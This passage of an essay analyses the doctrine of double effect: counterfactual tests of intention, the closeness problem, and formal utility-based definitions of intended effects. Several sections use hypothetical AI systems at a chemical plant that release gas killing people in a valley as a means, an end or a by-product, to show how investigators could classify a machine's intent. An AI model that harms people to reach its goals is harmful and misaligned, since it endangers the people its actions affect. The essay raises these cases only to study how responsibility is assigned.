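An agent may instead have a single purpose and two ways of achieving it. For example, a terror bomber may expect the deaths to break the enemy's morale, but believe that if everyone survived, the sight of their ruined homes would break it anyway. He would still fly if he expected no deaths, and the raid would still succeed. The test therefore classifies the deaths as unintended, whether we ask if he would still have acted or if he would have failed. Kamm's wording does better if he thinks the ruins alone are less likely to work, because he then has some reason to prefer a raid that also kills. If he thinks they would work just as well, her wording also classifies the deaths as unintended.

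Duff thinks it matters how seriously the agent takes the alternative. The swindler in his example has an either-or intention only if he relies on Pat's generosity as a real possibility. If he thinks there is only a very slim chance that she will pay without believing the letter, he intends to deceive her and merely hopes that she will pay even if the deception fails.

One remedy is to remove the alternative too, by supposing that the bomber expects no deaths and also thinks ruined homes would not affect morale. He would then have no reason to fly, whereas a tactical bomber would still fly to destroy a factory. But this version of the test also wrongly counts the deaths as intended by a bomber who was relying only on the ruins, and who knew that deaths would have the same effect but did not want to use them. To tell these two bombers apart, we need to know which route each was relying on.

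### A welcome bonus

An agent may also be glad of a harm he is not aiming at. Roughley calls this welcoming an effect, and treats it as the positive counterpart of accepting one. On his account, a person who chooses a package of effects aims at the part he thinks justifies the choice. A tactical bomber who dislikes the people near the factory may welcome their deaths, but if he thinks only the factory's destruction justifies the raid, the deaths are a by-product.

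Deaths that the bomber would welcome as a bonus are harder to classify if they would not have persuaded him to fly but would have decided his choice between two equally useful factories. Suppose there is only one factory. He would still bomb it if nobody lived nearby, and he would not think the raid had failed. But he would have had a reason to switch to a populated target if there had been one, so the deaths are intended on Kamm's wording. This seems right if he already gave the deaths some weight in deciding to fly, but wrong if he would have considered them only to break a tie, because no tie arose and they played no part in what he did.

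The following table shows how the three wordings apply to the clearer cases, assuming that the agent with a backup route would still act if he had to rely on it and that Kamm is right about the rebuilding case.

| Case | Correct classification of the harm | Would the agent still have acted? | Would the action have failed? | Any reason to hold back or switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient purposes, and he wants both | Intended | Wrong | Right | Right |
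| Two sufficient purposes, and either satisfies him fully | Intended | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A less reliable backup route | Intended | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| An equally reliable backup route | Intended | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A welcome bonus to which he gives no weight | By-product | Right | Right | Right |
| Rebuilding delayed by grief | Condition of acting | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

### What intentions do in a plan

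Michael Bratman's account looks at what an intention does once an agent has it. As Roughley summarises it, someone who intends a result ought rationally to do three things:

- work out how to bring it about, and form whatever further intentions this requires;
- avoid forming intentions that conflict with it;
- try to bring it about, which usually involves keeping track of progress and adjusting.

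A terror bomber has to work out how to cause deaths, for example by finding out when most people will be at home. He cannot also agree to a plan to evacuate the city before the raid, and if he sees people fleeing east, he will turn east after them. The tactical bomber does none of this, though he may still think hard about whether to accept the deaths. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* describes a bomber who takes the deaths of children "quite seriously into account", though they remain an expected side effect.

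According to Roughley, Bratman denies that this bomber intends the deaths even as part of a package. Bratman's reason is that the bomber is not disposed to work out how to kill the children, or to try to kill them if he could destroy the munitions without doing so. Roughley thinks this begs the question. In his view, the bomber intends the package of destruction and deaths, but only because he believes the two are inseparable, and he could drop that intention if they turned out to be separable. The disagreement is mainly about what to call the bomber's attitude to the package, since Roughley agrees that the bomber is not aiming at the deaths.

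Bratman's account handles several purposes and backup routes better than the counterfactual test. The bomber with two sufficient purposes may time his raid for when the streets are full, even though he would have flown over empty ones. A swindler may work hard to make the widow's story convincing, even though he thinks Pat might pay without believing it. Both are working out how to bring about an effect they could have done without. The account can also distinguish a bomber who relies on deaths to break morale from one who relies on ruined homes, if they choose different bombs or targets.

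The three roles give different answers in the rebuilding case. Kamm's planners do not work out how to kill civilians, and they would not try again if the civilians survived, so two of the roles suggest that they do not intend the deaths. But they could not consistently agree to evacuate the civilians first, because the raid would then be pointless. So the deaths do limit what else they can plan, as conditions of acting generally do. The hosts of the party could not send their friends home before the cleaning started, even though they were not giving the party to make their friends feel indebted. Ruling out conflicting plans is therefore weak evidence of intention, and whether the agent works to bring the effect about matters more.

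Even working to bring about an effect can be misleading evidence of intention. Markoč's bomber, who cannot see the factory through the clouds, might continue the raid until he saw dead civilians. He would seem to be tracking their deaths and adjusting his attack to cause them, but he is using the deaths to find out whether he has hit the factory, and would stop doing so if he had a better sign. Conversely, an agent who gives up after one attempt may still have intended the harm, but only on certain conditions.

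Bratman's account is most useful when a plan has several stages and leaves a record of choices and corrections, and less useful when a single step is certain to cause the harm. The end, means and by-product systems only have to open a valve, so none has to work out how to kill anyone, reject a conflicting plan or correct its course. To find out which of them intended the deaths, we would have to ask what each would have done if the gas would not have killed anyone. Bratman's account then depends on the same kind of counterfactual question as the test.

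## How narrowly the harm is described

To apply the counterfactual test, we have to say which effect we are imagining away. For the terror bomber, we imagined that nobody would die, but that could happen in two ways. The people of the city might be visibly alive the next morning, or they might lie in the ruins looking dead and recover once the war was over. In the first case, the enemy's morale would hold and the bomber would have no reason to fly. In the second, morale would break as planned, so he would still have a reason to fly. If the second case is the right one to imagine, the test implies that he did not intend the deaths.

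We can describe a harm so narrowly that even a plain case of intended killing comes out as unintended. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Joshua Stuchlik (2021) explains in *The Closeness Problem* that it is supposed to arise because intentions are so fine-grained that in nearly any situation an agent need not intend harm.

### Seeming dead until the war ends

Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, starts with a harmless example in which a politician breaks up a trade union into quarrelling local branches to stop it from calling a strike in December. He is rightly sure that the union will never reunite, but he only cares about that month. If he had expected it to recover in January and flourish for years, he would have been just as keen to break it up. It seems fair to say that he intended to put the union out of action for December, and merely foresaw that it would be out of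 action for good.

Bennett then applies the same reasoning to the terror bomber. The bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" for long enough that people believe they are dead, and he needs this belief to last long enough to shorten the war. He does not need their condition to be permanent, so he does not need them to be dead. All three wordings of the test give this result. If he had expected the civilians to revive after the surrender, he would still have flown, his raid would still have succeeded, and he would have had no reason to prefer a target where the dead stayed dead. Similarly, an arsonist needs a building to be in cinders only until the insurance company pays.

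Duff's point about the swindler, that we must apply the test in light of what the agent believed, does not solve this problem. Bennett's bomber is certain that the people will die, and has no hope of making them seem dead without killing them. But their permanent death does no more for him before the surrender than their lying lifeless for a few months would. Bennett finds this result absurd, and is inclined to infer that no firm theory of what people intend as a means will give only answers we think are true.

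One reply is that the bomber had to make people look dead somehow. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* points out that he did this by killing them, not by using holograms or mind-altering drugs. In *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, William FitzPatrick (2006) describes the bomber as dropping bombs to kill people, killing them to make them look dead, and making them look dead to demoralise the enemy. On this account, killing them is an earlier means. But FitzPatrick sees that the bomber can answer that the bombs' effects on people's bodies make them look dead, and that he intended those effects but did not need the people to die as well.

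Bennett also considers a suggestion by Gilbert Harman about someone who has never thought of putting people out of action and killing them as separate things. Harman suggests we should not say that this person intended only to put them out of action, even if he would have acted the same way had he expected only that. Bennett thinks this helps very little, because a bomber only has to imagine the dead reviving to have the distinction in mind. It would also mean that a bomber who had thought of the distinction might not intend deaths that a comrade who had not would intend.

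### The explorer in the cave

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, had already raised the problem with a story about cave explorers. A fat man leading the party out gets stuck in the mouth of the cave. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they use it, then argue that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces or blast him out of the cave. Foot thinks supporters of the doctrine of double effect would rightly reject this argument.

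Yet the counterfactual test supports the explorers. We remove the death and keep everything else by supposing that the dynamite clears the opening and the man somehow survives. The explorers would still have lit the fuse, and their plan would have worked. They would have had no reason to look for a deadlier explosive. They needed only a clear opening, so moving the man was a means and his death was a by-product.

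FitzPatrick points out that we cannot answer the explorers as we first answered the bomber, because they do not blow the man up *by* killing him. The same is true of a surgeon who crushes an unborn child's skull to save a woman in labour, because he needs the head to be smaller but does not need the child to die. Bennett readily accepts that this surgeon does not intend the death, yet he finds the same conclusion about the terror bomber absurd. We therefore cannot rely on a sense of absurdity to decide which descriptions are too narrow.

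### Counting what is too close

Foot says that crushing the skull and the child's death are "much too close" for the principle to treat them differently. She admits it is hard to say where to draw the line and asks what the criterion of closeness could be.

Certainty that people will die cannot be what makes their deaths intended, because the tactical bomber is also certain of it. It doesn't help to say that blowing a man up simply *is* killing him. Bennett replies that someone can intend an action under one description and not under another. A man who pulls a trigger and so kills his wife may have intended only to pull the trigger, even though pulling it may be the same action as killing her.

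Closeness cannot be a matter of distance from the narrowest description either. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, imagines people burying a time capsule marked not to be opened until 2350. They intentionally put a tin in the ground and tell the people of 2350 about life in their own time. They also give looters in the twenty-second century something to steal. This arguably lies between the other two, but they do not do it intentionally. So if we start from the narrowest description and work outwards until we reach a death, we may also include effects that the agent was not aiming at.

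FitzPatrick proposes a more exact criterion. A harm is too close to an intended effect if that effect constitutes the harm, rather than merely causing it, and the agent knows this. Being blown to bits constitutes being killed, so the explorers intended the man's death. Destroying a factory only causes the deaths of people nearby, so the tactical bomber did not intend them. As Markoč explains the view, the link must also be natural rather than conventional. A student who gets a failing grade may lose her financial aid, but only because of rules that someone could change, so a teacher can intend the grade without intending the loss.

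Markoč suspects that this natural link is just causation under normal conditions. If so, diverting a trolley towards a man trapped on a side track constitutes killing him. The trapped man is an essential part of the case, so one cannot avoid this result by replying that most side tracks are empty and that a trolley can normally be diverted without killing anyone. If we may leave him out, we may also suppose that the terror bomber's bombs explode harmlessly in the air. Markoč adds that we can intend something under one description without intending it under every other. Someone who intends to save five people need not intend to save a prime number of people, even if he knows that five is prime.

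FitzPatrick's criterion works better for the explorer than for the bomber, because being in pieces is hardly different from being dead. But whether the bomber's means constitutes killing depends on how we describe it. Hitting people with ordinary lethal bombs arguably constitutes killing them, but hitting them hard enough to make them look dead does not, because someone could look dead and survive. We can use the criterion to work out how two effects are related once we have described them, but not to decide how to describe the first one.

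### Asking whether the agent meant to involve the victim

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) asks whether the agent intended to affect someone in a way that would bring harm, even if the agent did not intend the harm itself. *Quinn on Double Effect* (John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and David Copp, 1993) quotes his definition, in which the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm at least partly as a result. The terror bomber needs his bombs to fall on people, and the explorers need the blast to move the man. The tactical bomber needs nothing from the people who live near the factory. Quinn can therefore distinguish the two pilots without deciding whether either of them intended a death.

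Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's definition is too broad. In one of their cases, Jack wants to be alone in the library with Mary, so he tricks Sam into going to a coffeehouse. Jack foresees that one of the drunk drivers racing in the area will kill Sam. The death is no use to Jack, so it is a by-product. But Jack deliberately got Sam out of the library, and Sam died as a result, so Quinn's definition puts Jack in the same class as the terror bomber.

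Quinn could reply that the harm must come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that serves the agent's purpose. This clears Jack, because Sam's absence from the library served his purpose, while the journey to the coffeehouse killed Sam. But it also clears the terror bomber. It served his purpose for the civilians to seem dead, and he could say that actually killing them was incidental. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still has to explain how close the harm must be to what the agent intends.

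It can also be unclear what counts as involving someone. Quinn discusses a case he attributes to David Lewis, in which enemy leaders watching a city from far away see the bombs explode and are convinced, an instant before anyone dies, that the city has been destroyed. Quinn says that the bomber still intends to involve the people, by exploding bombs over them. Fischer and colleagues change the case so that an optical illusion convinces the leaders during the plane's final approach, and the bombs then drop automatically. Unless an illusion about people counts as involving them, Quinn has to treat this bomber differently from the first, although his raid seems just as bad.

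Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argued in 2015 that the proposed solutions to the closeness problem fall short. Markoč cites them on the difficulties with theories that try to extend the intention to the harm itself, such as FitzPatrick's. But he also lists them with Quinn as proponents of asking about the victim's involvement. If he is right, they reject attempts to show that the terror bomber intended death, but not every attempt to distinguish him from the tactical bomber. Stuchlik (2017) replied to them in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect*.

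Markoč thinks that involvement can be described narrowly too. The explorers might say that they intended only to press a switch that set off the dynamite, just as a bystander intends only to press a switch that diverts a trolley. Quinn's question can still sort these harms, because the explorers need something to happen to the man in the cave, while the bystander doesn't need anything to happen to the man on the side track.

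Quinn's approach may also be closest to how people judge such cases. Simon Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, compared it with closeness theories and a strict notion of intention, and concluded that a version of Quinn's account best fitted existing studies of people's moral judgments.

### Letting ordinary descriptions decide

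Chappell thinks agents cannot choose how to describe their own intentions. Someone who understands guns, points one at your head and pulls the trigger intends to kill you, whatever he tells himself. Our shared conventions for describing actions determine what he intends, just as the conventions of English determine what a speaker has said. By these conventions, cutting off a baby's head is inseparable from killing it, and Chappell would presumably say the same about blowing up the explorer.

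Chappell accepts that conventions differ between societies. Deliberately belching after a meal insults your host in Reigate but, Chappell has heard, compliments him in Riyadh. Within each society, though, the conventions still give an objective answer. They may leave some cases unsettled, but Chappell replies that what we intend may be unsettled in those cases too.

But competent speakers can disagree even about familiar cases. Chappell says that someone who diverts a trolley towards one man to save five does not kill him, and that no normal person would call it killing without qualification. Foot says that a driver who steers a runaway tram in this way would kill the man on the track. Neither thinks that the death is intended, but Chappell's explanation appeals to how people would describe the action, and Foot describes it differently. Relying on people's descriptions may also bring in their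 moral verdicts, if Knobe is right that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

### Accepting the narrow verdict

The remaining response is to agree that neither the terror bomber nor the explorers intended death. Bennett said he would be astonished if the moralists he was criticising gave this response, but some philosophers have accepted similar conclusions. Chappell quotes Germain Grisez, who holds that a surgeon who crushes a child's skull may be proposing only to change its dimensions. Lawrence Masek discusses Lily, who takes Otto's organs to save five people. He says she does not intend Otto's death, because the organs, not the killing, save the five. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone who can stop an attacker only by using a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would accept that the defender can intend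 only to incapacitate the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him.

Chappell once defended a strict view of this kind but now rejects it, because it gives everyone an excuse. Even a concentration camp guard could say that he intended only to keep his job by mixing one chemical with another.

This objection is serious if we use the test to decide whom to excuse, but it matters less if we only want to sort effects. On the narrow view, the terror bomber still intends to do terrible damage to the bodies of civilians, and the explorers still intend to blow a man apart. The tactical bomber intends no such damage. Bennett himself mentions that we could say the terror bomber intends a lengthy disintegration of civilians' bodies. The test would then still distinguish the two pilots, although it would no longer count death as the terror bomber's means.

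### One plan, two classifications

Suppose two investigators agree on every fact about the terror bomber. He would have stayed at home if he had expected the civilians to be walking about the next day. He would have flown if he had expected them to lie lifeless until the surrender and then recover. He knew they would in fact die. One investigator follows Chappell and classifies the deaths as a means, while the other accepts the narrow verdict and classifies them as a by-product. More evidence about what the bomber believed and wanted would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about that.

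The test's verdict therefore always depends on how the effect is described, and philosophers have not agreed on which description to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the problem's strongest version may be an unsolved dilemma.

The narrow verdict depends least on human practices when the agent is a machine. If we know what the system believes and values, and have a list of possible effects, we can remove each effect in turn and see whether the system would still make the same choice. Anyone using the same list would get the same answers, but those answers depend on which effects the list separates. A system that represents people only as alive or dead has no separate category for people who merely seem dead, and whoever builds a causal model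 of its decision chooses how finely to divide the effects.

Quinn's question can also give a single answer in many cases if we imagine that the people were absent, rather than that they survived. We then don't have to choose a description of the harm. The terror bomber would not bomb an empty city, and the explorers would not use dynamite if nobody was blocking the way out. The tactical bomber would still attack the factory if nobody lived nearby. But this check shows only that the plan depended on the people, not on their deaths. Jack would not have told his story if Sam had not been in the library, yet Sam's death was still a by-product.

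FitzPatrick's criterion depends partly on human descriptions. Being blown to bits kills a person regardless of custom, so under this criterion the answer should be the same for a pilot and for a machine that knows this. But we have to describe what the machine intended before we can ask what the intended thing constitutes. Appealing to closeness without a criterion leaves even more to human judgment.

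Chappell's approach relies on human practices throughout, so two societies with different conventions could classify the same plan by a machine differently. Both might lack a settled description for a plan unlike anything people do.

A machine might also classify things differently from us. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a gunman hired to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo. He shoots the zookeeper and argues that he intended only to kill a mammal. The counterfactual test supports him, since he would have shot a zebra just as readily. His defence sounds like a quibble because he knew that the keeper was human. A machine that classified everything only as "mammal" or "not mammal" would not know this, so if it shot the keeper, it really would have intended only to kill a mammal.

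Investigators can avoid some of these disputes by recording what a system needed to happen to people, for how long, and whether it knew that they would die. The duration matters because Bennett's argument relies on his bomber needing people to seem dead only until the war ends. The means system at the chemical plant may have no such time limit. If it must stop the people in the valley from ever shutting down the plant, incapacitating them for a few months is not enough.

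## Computing intention from beliefs and values

If we know exactly what an agent believes and values, we can calculate what it would have done in the imagined situation. The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and the agent's utility, which is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. We then assume that the agent takes the action with the highest utility or, if it is unsure what will happen, the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

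### The three systems in numbers

Three variables are enough to describe the three systems at the chemical plant. Each equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A stands for opening the valve, D for the deaths of the people in the valley, and G for the goal of higher output. For the by-product system, higher output means faster production. For the other two, it means nobody shuts the plant down.

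| System | Deaths | Output | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | D = A | G = A | 10G − A |
| Means | D = A | G = D | 10G − A |
| End | D = A | G = D | 10D − A |

Opening the valve subtracts 1 from each system's utility, say for wear on the equipment, and achieving its goal adds 10. Each system therefore gets 9 by opening the valve and 0 by leaving it shut, so all three open it. In the end system's model, the deaths also keep the works running, but the system attaches no value to that.

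To test an effect, we replace its equation with a fixed value. Everything that depends on the effect then changes and everything else stays the same, which automatically gives us the right imagined situation. Setting D to 0 is like giving everyone in the valley a gas mask, whereas jamming the valve would mean setting A to 0.

The removal version of the test removes the deaths by setting D to 0 whatever the system does. The by-product system still gets 9 from opening the valve, so it does. The means system would lose 1 by opening the valve and get no output, and the end system would lose 1 and get no deaths, so both leave it shut.

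The guarantee version sets D to 1 whatever the system does, as if a landslide were about to kill everyone in the valley anyway. The by-product system still has to open the valve to speed up production. The means system can now leave the valve shut and get 10 instead of 9, because the landslide will kill the people who would have closed the works. The end system can also leave the valve shut, because the deaths it values will happen anyway.

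Under both versions, the deaths count as intended for the means and end systems. To tell these two systems apart, we guarantee higher output whether or not the valve is opened, and let the deaths depend on the valve as before. The table gives each system's utility from opening the valve, then from leaving it shut.

| Change to the model | By-product system | Means system | End system |
|---|---|---|---|
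| None | 9 or 0: opens | 9 or 0: opens | 9 or 0: opens |
| No deaths (D = 0) | 9 or 0: opens | −1 or 0: leaves shut | −1 or 0: leaves shut |
| Deaths guaranteed (D = 1) | 9 or 0: opens | 9 or 10: leaves shut | 9 or 10: leaves shut |
| Output guaranteed (G = 1) | 9 or 10: leaves shut | 9 or 10: leaves shut | 9 or 0: opens |

If output is guaranteed, only the end system still opens the valve. The means and by-product systems both leave it closed, so this question has to come second.

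The means and end systems have the same equations, in which output rises exactly when people die. Their utilities therefore agree on every outcome that either system could bring about. They differ only over combinations that the equations rule out, such as higher output with everyone alive. We can calculate whether the deaths are a means or an end only because we have specified how much each system would value those combinations.

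### When removing and guaranteeing give different answers

The removal and guarantee versions always give the same result for a single effect when its value is simply added to the value of everything else, because in both the agent still acts only if the other effects justify acting. The results can differ when one effect changes the value of another.

For example, a terror bomber believes that ruined homes would break the enemy's morale as surely as deaths would. Breaking morale is worth 10 to him, and flying is worth −1. If we remove the deaths, the ruins still break morale and he flies for a gain of 9, so the removal version counts the deaths as unintended. If we guarantee the deaths, morale breaks even if he stays at home, which gives him 10 instead of 9, so the guarantee version counts the deaths as intended. None of the philosophers' three wordings did so when the backup route was equally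 reliable.

But the guarantee version also counts the ruins as intended, and it gives the same answers for a bomber who was relying only on the ruins. The two bombers have the same beliefs and values, so no test that uses only those can tell them apart.

### Removing parts of an influence diagram

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), turned the removal version into a general definition. They draw the agent's situation as an influence diagram, a causal model in the form of a graph with separate nodes for decisions, events and what the agent values. Their procedure has three steps:

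1. Work out the agent's best policy, meaning the choice it should make at each decision, and the best outcome it can foresee from that policy.
2. Remove a set of nodes from the diagram and work out the best policy again.
3. If the policy has changed, and removing a smaller set would not have changed it, the agent intended the foreseen values of the nodes in that set.

In the ordinary trolley case, saving the five people is worth 5 to the bystander, and the death of the man on the side track counts as a loss of 1. The bystander still throws the switch if we remove the nodes for the man, but not if we remove the nodes for the five, because throwing the switch counts as a small loss. He therefore intends to save the five, and the man's death is a by-product.

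Because the procedure removes sets of nodes, it also gives the right answer about the bomber who would fly for either of two purposes alone. His policy changes only when we remove both, so he intended both.

The definition also covers plans with several steps. In one of the researchers' cases, a trolley is heading for one person. The agent can divert it onto a side track with five people on it, then use a second switch to send it onto an empty track. Someone who looked only at the first switch would see the agent sending the trolley towards five people. The best policy uses both switches, so the agent intends to save all six.

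Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, points out that the instruction to "remove" a node is not quite clear. If we delete D from the means system's model, the equation G = D has no value for D. Ashton instead keeps the node but doesn't allow it to take the value the agent foresaw. When D has only two possible values, this is the same as setting it to 0.

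*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) uses formal logic without utilities, and removes the people or things involved in an effect instead of the effect itself. If the goal is still achieved, the effect was a side effect. Otherwise it was a means. This works for the terror bomber, because bombing an empty city would cause no deaths to break morale. It seems to fail for the means system. If there were nobody in the valley, nobody would shut down the works, so the system would achieve its goal and the killings would count as a side effect. To avoid this mistake, we have to ask whether the system would still need to open the valve, which it would not if the valley were empty. The same mistake would arise whenever an AI system kills people because they are in its way.

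### The trolley study

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared their model with the judgments of 100 people recruited online. Participants read about Hank, who diverts a trolley from a main track to a side track. The study used 11 layouts, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. For each layout, participants said whether Hank had thrown the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, whether he had done it in order not to kill those on the main track, and whether it was morally permissible.

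The model also had to infer Hank's values. It began with a low probability that he wanted anyone dead and revised it based on whom he had saved and whom he had killed. Participants were most likely to say that he meant to kill when the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when his brother was on the side track. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

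This is evidence about how people attribute intentions, not about whether those attributions are correct. Hank is fictional, so he had no actual intention to compare with the participants' judgments or the model's output.

The experiment also did not test the distinction between means and by-products. Every layout had a simple side track, where killing the people could not help to save anyone else, so the deaths could be a by-product or something Hank wanted for its own sake, but not a means. For the Loop case, where hitting the man stops the trolley, the researchers relied on an earlier finding that people think throwing the switch is less permissible there. Their model offers an explanation for this finding, but the correlation of 0.97 does not support that explanation.

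### Guaranteeing a minimal set

Kleiman-Weiner and the computer scientist Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, later based a definition on the guarantee version. It works as follows:

1. List one or more other actions that the agent could have taken. These are the *reference actions*.
2. Choose a set of effects and fix each at the value it would have had under the action the agent actually chose.
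3. Work out how much utility the agent would now expect from each reference action. The set passes if at least one of them is as good as the chosen action was.
4. Check whether any smaller part of the set would also have passed. If not, it is a *minimal set*, and the agent intended to affect everything in it.

A further rule identifies which result the agent intended. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat the best result that the agent thought possible as the intended one. Ward and colleagues later replaced this rule.

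The requirement that the set be minimal excludes by-products. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 to Louis, while Sibella's is worth nothing. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so Rufus's death passes the test by itself. The deaths of Rufus and Sibella together also pass, but that set is not minimal, so Louis does not intend to kill Sibella.

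In a second version, each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if she were about to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both were going to die anyway, so the minimal set contains both deaths and he intends both.

This works for Louis because the two deaths matter equally to him. When one reason is weaker than another, the definition can miss it. Suppose the bomber values destroying a factory at 10 and killing civilians at 3, and counts the raid itself as a loss of 4. Flying then gives him 9. If the factory were going to be destroyed anyway, he would get 10 by staying at home, so the factory's destruction passes the test by itself. If only the deaths were guaranteed, he would get 3 at home and would still fly. The deaths pass only together with the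 factory's destruction, and that set is not minimal because the factory's destruction passes without them. The definition therefore counts the deaths as unintended, although they were part of his reason for flying. The 2015 definition has the same flaw.

### Choosing the reference actions

We can correct this mistake by comparing the raid with bombing a second factory instead of with staying at home. Suppose the second factory is equally important and equally dangerous to attack, but nobody lives nearby. Bombing it would be worth 6 to the bomber. If the civilians were going to die whichever factory he bombed, bombing the second would be worth 9, the same as bombing the first. The deaths now pass the test on their own, so he intended them. This is the guarantee version of Kamm's question about switching targets.

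If the raid on the second factory is the only reference action, however, destroying a factory no longer counts as intended, because both raids achieve it. To find both of the bomber's purposes, we also need to compare the raid with staying at home.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that including every possible action can also go wrong. In their example, the philanthropist Daniel values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and any programme costs him 1 to run. One programme would support five schools and four clinics, and is worth 8 to him. Another would support two schools and five clinics, and is worth 6. He chooses the first, and surely intends to support both schools and clinics.

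If five schools were guaranteed, though, the second programme would be worth 9, so the schools pass alone. If four clinics were guaranteed, no other action would be worth more than 5, so the clinics do not pass alone. So when we consider every alternative, Daniel intends to support only the schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, neither the schools nor the clinics pass alone, and he intends to support both.

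Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an agent's action with whatever the agent would do by default, and also with actions that would be appropriate from other points of view, such as the action society considers moral. They imagine a man who can save either George or both Tom and Jim, and who saves George because saving the other two would ruin his new shoes. He intends only to save George if his action is compared with doing nothing, but he also intends to protect his shoes if it is compared with saving Tom and Jim.

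For a harmful action, a sensible reference action is the best alternative that would have avoided the harm. But investigators have to choose the reference action, so two who agree on everything the agent believed and valued could still reach different verdicts. They could settle the disagreement by arguing about which alternatives were relevant, and could report the verdict for each.

Checking every set of effects can also take a long time. Twenty effects can form more than a million sets, and each extra effect doubles the number. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect that in practice only a few outcomes will affect an agent's utility, which would keep the calculation manageable.

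### Choosing the variables

The verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a student who studies for an exam. Studying gets her good grades, which get her a job. She values the grades at 10, the job at 10 and studying itself at −1, for a total of 19. She seems to intend both the grades and the job.

If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and the student would get 20 without studying, so the grades alone pass the test. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get 10 without studying, so she would still study. The job is therefore not part of any minimal set, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get it. To fix this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and attach the value of 10 to that feeling instead of to the grades. Guaranteeing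 the feeling does not bring her the job, so she would stop studying only if both were guaranteed, and the two together now form a minimal set.

The same problem could make the definition miss an intention to kill. Suppose another system at the chemical plant values higher output at 10 and deaths at 10, and that faster production itself gives off the deadly gas. Opening the valve is worth 19 to the system. If we guarantee faster production, the deaths follow, and the system gets 20 with the valve shut. If we guarantee only the deaths, it gets 10 with the valve shut and 19 with it open, so it still opens the valve. Under the definition, the deaths are therefore unintended, even though the system wants them for their own sake and would have opened the valve for them alone.

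The student's remedy works here too. We can add a variable for the income from higher output and let the system value that income instead of the output. The income and the deaths then form a minimal set. More generally, each thing an agent values should have its own variable, and nothing else the agent values should depend on it.

In the Loop case, whether the killing counts as intended depends on the modeller's choice of variables. One model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping, and the hit causes the other two. If the hit were guaranteed, the five would be safe without anyone throwing the switch, so the bystander intends to hit him. If only the death were guaranteed, the trolley would carry on towards the five, so the bystander does not intend to kill him. Another model has a single variable for the man being hit and killed, which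 stops the trolley, so in that model the bystander intends the death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the bystander cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This ties the choice of variable to what the agent believes, but it does not solve the closeness problem for agents who can imagine hitting him without killing him.

Both definitions can class a harm as unintended even when it is certain. Ashton applies them to the owner of a plane who blows it up in flight to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. The owner gains only from the payout and counts the deaths as a loss, so both definitions class the deaths as a side effect.

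Ashton also objects that the 2018 definition requires a utility for situations that make no sense, such as an insurance payout without an explosion. The same problem arises for the means system. We assumed that it would value higher output at 10 even if everyone in the valley were alive. If it instead valued output only when the deaths had produced it, it would make the same choice in every situation that could actually arise. But it would still open the valve if output were guaranteed, so we would reclassify the deaths as an end. We can look up the utilities for such situations if someone has programmed the system with an explicit utility function, but otherwise the modeller has to supply them.

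### Computing the rebuilding case

We can apply the definitions to Kamm's planners, who bomb a military facility only because the community will be too busy grieving to rebuild it. Let A = 1 if the planners bomb and 0 if they don't. Bombing causes both the destruction of the facility, F, and the civilian deaths, D, so F = A and D = A. Lasting success, S, equals 1 only if F and D both equal 1. Success adds 10 to the planners' utility and bombing subtracts 1, so their utility is 10S − A. This equals 9 if they bomb and 0 if they don't.

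Under the removal version, the deaths are intended. Without them there is no lasting success, and the planners would lose 1 by bombing.

The guarantee version takes a little more work, as we have to check each set:

- If only the deaths are guaranteed, the facility survives unless the planners bomb it. They would get 0 by holding back, so they still bomb.
- If only the destruction is guaranteed, nobody is grieving and the community rebuilds. The planners would again get 0 by holding back, so they still bomb.
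- If both are guaranteed, the planners get 10 by holding back, which is better than the 9 they get from bombing.

The destruction and the deaths therefore form a minimal set, and the planners intend both. Lasting success also passes the test on its own, so they intend that too.

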